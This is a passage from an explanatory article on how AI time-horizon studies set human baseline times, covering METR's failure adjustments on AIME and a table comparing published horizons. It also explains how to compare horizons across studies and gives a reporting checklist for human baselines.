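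The human times in METR's comparison come from several different groups of people. For its own software suite, METR mostly used timed attempts by professionals. For OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer from screenshots, it used the lengths of recorded human demonstrations. For WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, it used records of human sessions. For problems from the MATH benchmark, Kwa built a simple timing app and attempted some himself.

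METR also treated failed human attempts differently across benchmarks. It ignored them in its main suite. For OSWorld, where people succeeded on 72% of tasks, it divided the human times by 0.72, which made the estimated length of every task about 1.4 times as long.

The adjustment has a much larger effect on a practice version of AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam with 15 questions in 180 minutes. Nobody timed people on individual questions, so Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. He then divided each time by the chance that someone near the top 250 in the United States gets the question right, from 98% on the easiest to 10% on the hardest. This increases the time for the hardest question from 24 minutes to four hours.

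The range of task lengths therefore grows from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 49, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. METR reports that horizons on this exam doubled about every three months. Without the adjustment for failure, the same progress would span fewer than half as many doublings, and the doubling time would be roughly seven months. Using the best contestants as the baseline would have a similar effect, because they rarely fail even the hard questions. METR chose a lower level of ability to keep the exam roughly consistent with its other baselines.

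For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR could not fit a slope, so it assumed its usual value of 0.6. When METR tested this assumption on its own task suite, the resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope is much steeper, and the assumption overstated how fast horizons grew.

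Easy-to-obtain substitutes for human time were worse at predicting AI success. For example, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether o1 could complete it. METR suggests reporting plain success rates in such cases.

### The main studies side by side

The table shows how little the published figures have in common. "Professionals" here means skilled people who are new to the task.

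| Study | Work | Baseline population | How human times were set | Success level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) | Software, machine learning, security | Professionals | 71% timed, 29% estimated; geometric mean of successes | 50% | 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI's data, as adjusted by Naam | AI research at OpenAI | Unspecified | Estimated | 80% | 16 minutes |
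| Google's data, from Naam | AI research at Google | Unclear | Unclear | 80% | 9 minutes |
| AISI | Security | Experts | Timed, with few times for the six longest tasks | 80% | Doubling every 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, from The Decoder | Offensive security | Ten professional security experts | Expert testing | 50% | About 3 hours; doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Petrov and Volkov | Hacking competition | Top 1% of teams | Timed; median | 50% | 1.3 hours |
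| METR | Practice AIME | Contestants near the US top 250 | Estimated, then divided by success rate | 50% | Doubling about every 3 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Written tasks from many occupations | Workers with at least six months' experience | Estimated | 50% | About 100 hours at the minimum acceptable quality, all models together |

The longest horizon in the table is nearly 700 times the shortest. Most of that spread is unrelated to which models the studies tested. Mertens and colleagues included models from as early as 2023 and still found the longest horizon, because success in their survey hardly depended on task length.

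### How to compare two horizons

Time horizons from different studies should be compared at the same success level, using each study's own results. The usual rule that an 80% horizon is about a fifth of a 50% horizon holds only for slopes near METR's 0.6. On the October curve from OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon. On Mertens and colleagues' slope, it would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so no useful conversion exists. The studies should also have the same token limit for agents and the same rule on whether a task completed with human help counts as a success.

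The next step is to put the human times on one scale, which requires both groups to attempt some of the same tasks. Suppose a company's engineers and METR-style contractors each supply one time per task for 12 shared tasks, and the engineers are four times as fast. If individual times vary by METR's usual factor of 2.3, the 95% margin on that ratio is a factor of almost 2 in either direction. With 50 tasks, the margin shrinks to a factor of about 1.4. The tasks should cover the full range of lengths, because a ratio measured on ten-minute tasks may not hold for ten-hour ones.

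The converted horizon has to include that margin. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of 2 in either direction. Dividing by four gives a horizon of 80 minutes based on the engineers' times. Combining the two independent uncertainties gives a range from about 30 minutes to three and a half hours.

Naam's comparison lacks a measured ratio of this kind, but OpenAI could provide one without showing outsiders its code. It could use whatever method produced its time estimates on METR tasks that have measured human times. If the estimates were a third of METR's times, that would explain a factor of 3 in the discrepancy. OpenAI could also time some of its engineers on a few dozen METR tasks. This would show how much faster their skill makes them, but not how much they gain from knowing the company's code.

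Estimates do need this kind of check, since those in APEX-Agents were fairly accurate on average but some of METR's own were far off.

When two studies share no tasks, it is better to compare the growth rates of their time horizons than the horizons themselves, using the same period and success level. The doubling times from AISI (4.7 months) and Lyptus Research (5.7 months) come close to meeting these conditions. Even then, growth rates are comparable only if the ratio between the two human groups' speeds stays roughly constant as tasks get longer.

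### A checklist for human baselines

Better reporting would make many of these conversions easier. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) proposes a reporting checklist that covers how evaluators design a baseline, recruit people, run the tests, and analyse and document the results. The paper uses the checklist to review 115 published human baselines and finds many of them lacking in rigour or documentation.

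METR designs and runs its tests fairly well, but it recruits less well because its samples are small and it relies on professional contacts. Its analysis also falls short because its confidence intervals leave out differences between baseliners. Its public files give only one human time per task, so outsiders can't recalculate the results for faster or slower people.

AISI identifies its baseliners as experts and acknowledges that it has few human times on long tasks and that choosing other experts could have changed the results. Lyptus Research's ten security professionals are a clearly defined group, but so few that one or two unusually fast people could noticeably shorten the human times. METR's cross-domain study documents the source of the human times for each benchmark, so readers can see that some of these times rest on one person's judgement.

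OpenAI's September report explains how the company judged success and which cases it excluded, but not whose working time its estimates describe or who or what produced them. OpenAI could fill this most important gap in two sentences. For time horizons, Wei and colleagues' general checklist should also cover what share of the times were estimated, how failed attempts were treated, and which type of average was used to combine several times into one.
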